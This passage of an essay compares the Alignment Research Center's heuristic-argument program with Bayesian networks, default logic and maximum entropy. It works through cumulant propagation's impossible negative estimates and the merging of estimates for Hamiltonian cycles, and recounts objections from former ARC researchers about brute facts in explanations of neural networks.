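Probability theory can correct for selected evidence by treating the selection itself as evidence. If Holmes knows that a neighbour reports suspicious noises but never quiet nights, he can include that habit in his network. Christiano and colleagues agree that a robust estimate needs beliefs about how someone chose the arguments. For example, if a person looked for the argument that would raise the estimate most, their failure to find a stronger one is informative. A heuristic estimator as they define it makes no assumption about where its arguments came from, so it cannot reason this way.

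They thought the trouble was probably limited to badly behaved quantities like these sums, but wrote that a subtler version affecting ordinary quantities would call the whole project into question. ARC's later plan makes deliberate selection less of a concern, because a program that follows training would supply the advice. That program would have to be unbiased, or biased only in ways that do not matter.

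### Circuits as Bayesian networks

The strongest argument that heuristic arguments resemble Bayesian networks is that a Boolean circuit already is a Bayesian network, with the gates' truth tables as its probability tables. Gregory Cooper used networks of this kind to prove that exact inference is NP-hard. A heuristic estimator has to find the probability that the last node is 1, and Bayesian networks are designed for computing such probabilities.

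Pearl's method of reasoning by cases quickly gives the true probability that the three-input circuit outputs 1. Presuming independence at every gate gave 30/64. Gate C is 1 if the first and third inputs differ. They are equal half the time, and then the output is 0. When they differ, the output is 1 exactly when the second input is 0, which also happens half the time. The probability is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

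Both inputs of the last gate depend on C, so by the d-separation test they may be dependent. A standard inference algorithm for Bayesian networks does not presume independence when the graph leaves a path open. A heuristic estimator routinely does, even though it has the complete graph, because tracing the effects of every path would take too long. MYCIN's rules also ignored connections, but the program had no record of those connections.

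The methods of 1988 do not carry over directly because a junction tree is efficient when the graph has few arrows, and in the perceptrons that ARC studies, every unit receives a value from every unit in the previous layer. With 256 units in a layer, the junction tree would need a cluster of at least 257 variables. Even if each unit could only be on or off, the table for that cluster would have more than 10^77 entries. ARC's method relies instead on most of the dependences being weak, which is true of random weights but is not shown in the graph.

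Christiano and colleagues use a causal graph to explain another difference. One can reason forwards, from variables to those that depend on them, or backwards, from an observed variable to its likely causes. They compare a heuristic argument to reasoning forwards. The definition of a circuit implies facts about its structure, and these make the circuit output 1 more or less often. Someone who runs the circuit on random inputs, sees mostly 1s and expects more of them is reasoning backwards, because the outputs are evidence of some unknown fact about the structure.

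Their estimators therefore reason only forwards, while a Bayesian network can also reason backwards. Holmes reasons backwards when he infers a burglary from the alarm, and the earthquake explains the alarm away only because he can reason in this direction. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to need both directions. They concentrate on forward reasoning because researchers have done less to formalize it, and because they hope it will show why a neural network behaves as it does.

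Sampling is an alternative to heuristic arguments, as it was to exact inference in Bayesian networks. Researchers used it in those networks when exact inference was too slow, and in both settings it is weakest for rare events.

### A missing covariance

Cumulant propagation sometimes gives impossible answers, and the simplest example involves three variables. X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The program has found that Cov(X, Y) = 0.9 and Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9, but its list of pairs does not include X and Z. It now has to estimate the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out the square gives

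E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z)

The program uses 0 for anything it has not tracked, so it estimates the average of the square as −1.2, even though a square is never negative.

The two known covariances rule out the value 0. If X and Z are both this closely related to Y, they must be related to each other, and their covariance has to be between 0.62 and 1. Default logic would have blocked the assumption, because a default rule has to be consistent with all of the program's facts and conclusions. Cumulant propagation does not make this check. Adding it would not be enough, because the check would reject 0 without supplying another value.

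Maximum entropy supplies a value. Among the distributions that fit the known means, variances and covariances, it chooses the one with

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) × Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.9 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.81

This gives an estimate of −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42 for the square. Because the variables are jointly normal, the formula holds exactly when X and Z are conditionally independent given Y. So the program implicitly uses the Bayesian network X → Y → Z, which has no arrow between X and Z. The better default, which Tao's second heuristic also gives, is to assume that X and Z are connected only through Y.

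The error grows with longer chains. Suppose five variables, X₁ to X₅, each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with their neighbours, and the program has to estimate the variance of X₁ − X₂ + X₃ − X₄ + X₅. If it uses 0 for the six unknown covariances, it gets 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2. In the maximum-entropy distribution, variables two steps apart have a covariance of 0.81, those three steps apart 0.729, and those at the two ends 0.6561, which gives a variance of about 1.06.

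When the known covariances connect the variables in a tree, a program can calculate such a variance by working along the branches, in time proportional to the number of variables. Pearl's first message-passing algorithm was also fast on trees. For covariances in general, the program can avoid impossible answers by tracking every pair or by finding the maximum-entropy distribution, though this makes it moderately slower. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues could not solve the problem for higher-order cumulants. They had no efficient way to approximate the maximum-entropy guess for six variables together, even given the joint distribution of every five of them.

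In some cases there is no such guess to approximate. Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. If the program uses 0 for the unknown sixth cumulant, the average of X⁴ is 103 and the average of X⁶ is 1,515. The average of (100X − X³)² is then

10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085

(The paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 for the average of X⁴.) Maximum entropy cannot fix this, because no distribution reaches the maximum. A distribution that is normal except for an extremely rare, extremely large value fits the known cumulants. Making that value rarer and larger brings the entropy as close as one likes to that of a normal distribution, while the average of X⁶ grows without limit.

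Replacing every negative estimate of a square with 0 would hide the problem without solving it. Estimates would no longer add up as they should, and an answer of exactly 0 would mean that everything the program had not yet processed exactly cancelled everything it had processed.

Bayesian networks do not have this problem, because their tables always define exactly one joint distribution, which makes their probabilities safe to combine. In cumulant propagation, a list of cumulants with the missing values set to zero may not fit any distribution, just as probabilities elicited separately from an expert can turn out to be inconsistent.

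### Merging two estimates

Default logic gives two extensions for a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican, one in which he is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A heuristic estimator, by contrast, must combine two conflicting arguments into one number. Christiano and colleagues show how this can work on a problem about graphs in which every arrow has a weight.

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that follows the arrows, visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Its weight is the product of the weights of its arrows. The task is to estimate the total weight of all Hamiltonian cycles, which is too hard to calculate exactly in a large graph. With n points and an arrow from each to every other, there are (n − 1)! cycles. A crude estimate of the total is this number times the nth power of the average arrow weight.

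A cycle leaves every point exactly once, so one can try to improve the estimate by replacing the overall average with the average weight of the arrows out of each point and multiplying these averages together. A cycle also enters every point exactly once, so one can do the same with the arrows into each point. Both arguments are reasonable, but they generally give different answers.

Suppose a graph has 100 points, and every arrow has a weight of 1, with two exceptions. Arrows out of point A have double weight, and arrows into point B have triple weight, so the arrow from A to B has a weight of 6. Every cycle leaves A once and enters B once, so every cycle has a weight of exactly 6. The estimates of the average weight are:

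| Estimate | Average weight of a cycle |
|---|---|
| Overall average | 19.6 |
| Arrows out of each point | 14.5 |
| Arrows into each point | 8.1 |
| Merged | 6.0 |
| True value | 6 |

To merge the two arguments, Christiano and colleagues imagine drawing n arrows at random, with heavier arrows more likely. They presume that "one arrow leaves each point" and "one arrow enters each point" are independent events for such a draw. This gives

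merged estimate = (estimate from outgoing arrows × estimate from incoming arrows) / crude estimate

which here is 14.5 × 8.1 / 19.6 = 6.0. (The printed formula has an extra factor of (n − 1)!, apparently a misprint, since it would give the wrong total even if all the weights were equal.) Each argument multiplies the crude estimate by a ratio, 0.74 for outgoing arrows and 0.41 for incoming ones. Simple Bayes combines two symptoms in the same way, by multiplying likelihood ratios, and depends on a similar assumption.

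The assumption can also fail in the same way. When a few arrows are much heavier than the rest, the random draw often picks the same heavy arrow twice. This prevents both events at once, so the events are related, and the merged estimate can be worse than the crude one. Christiano and colleagues instead presume that the two events are conditionally independent given that no arrow appears twice. They report that the corrected estimates are typically much better than those from outgoing or incoming arrows alone. Their repair adds a common cause to the graph, as a designer would for the Chernobyl reports that came from a single telephone interview.

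On this problem, mathematicians settle a conflict between heuristic arguments as the probabilists did, by adding one more independence assumption that someone can later dispute. But they worked out by hand how to merge the arguments for this problem. Negative weights need special treatment because the positive and negative totals may nearly cancel, which can make the error much larger than the answer. Cumulant propagation has a general way to combine arguments, by merging their lists, but it can give negative estimates for squares. In 2022 nobody had a procedure that was both general and coherent.

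### Critics who worked at ARC

The most direct objection to this mixture of traditions comes from the former trial researcher, who recalls in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* thinking that logic and statistics were two separate subjects in which simple patterns often turn up. DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but it does not follow that a single theory combines chemistry and information theory. On this view, the argument about twin primes happens to involve both logic and statistics, which gives no reason to expect a formal system that contains both.

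A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson led the researcher to withdraw the strongest form of the objection. The no-coincidence principle had been missing from it. Suppose a circuit has a property that hardly any random function has, such as never producing a certain output, and we want to list every possible reason. Part of the circuit may search a finite range for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, and then the reason is a mathematical fact about that range. Or part of it may behave like a random function with 100 output bits. The chance of getting all zeros on a given input is then 2^−100, and the reason is statistical. The list would be incomplete without both kinds of reason, so the two subjects do belong together here.

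This is a good answer to the claim that the combination makes no sense, but it depends on accepting the principle. The researcher also cautioned that there is no single correct presumption of independence, because whether two parts of a program are independent is a mathematical question that has to be settled separately for each kind of program. Another reservation was that incompleteness and cryptography guarantee that some reasons will stay hidden. The post recommends working on particular systems rather than a universal theory, and ARC has largely done so since, with its estimators for random perceptrons and similar problems. Bayesian networks also developed from particular problems, such as the diagnosis of nerve and muscle diseases that led to junction trees, while default logic began with a general definition.

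David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raised a different objection. He saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may include as brute facts. It has to include some, because a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" only because its training data did, and no analysis of its weights will give a deeper reason. But if the explanation may also include "the model behaves well when asked to", it is worthless for safety. Matolcsi also worried about explanations that go too deep. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both, and a program searching for the best explanation could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory.

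People who wrote default rules had a related difficulty. They had to decide which exceptions to mention and which to leave to the assumption of normality, and no logic could determine that choice. Bayesian networks do not remove the difficulty, since a designer still chooses the variables. ARC cannot leave the choice to a designer, because it wants a program to find the explanations.

Jacob Hilton replied that the agenda did not depend on the particular applications Matolcsi had criticized. He argued that a formal framework that worked convincingly on neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of their mechanisms would be. After further discussion, he conceded that any model realistic enough to raise safety concerns will have learned from real-world data, and that ARC therefore cannot avoid the question of brute facts. He still thought the question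 would be easier to answer once a working notion of explanation existed.

By 2026, ARC's answer was to make an exception for real-world inputs. An explanation may include brute facts about the data, but not about what the network computes from the data, and simpler facts are preferred. For example, it could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is a simple regularity. It would not assume that a certain model always behaves well, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself. This gives Matolcsi's line a definite position, but ARC has not yet shown that a program can find it in a trained network. ARC expects to test the idea fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, where there are no brute facts.
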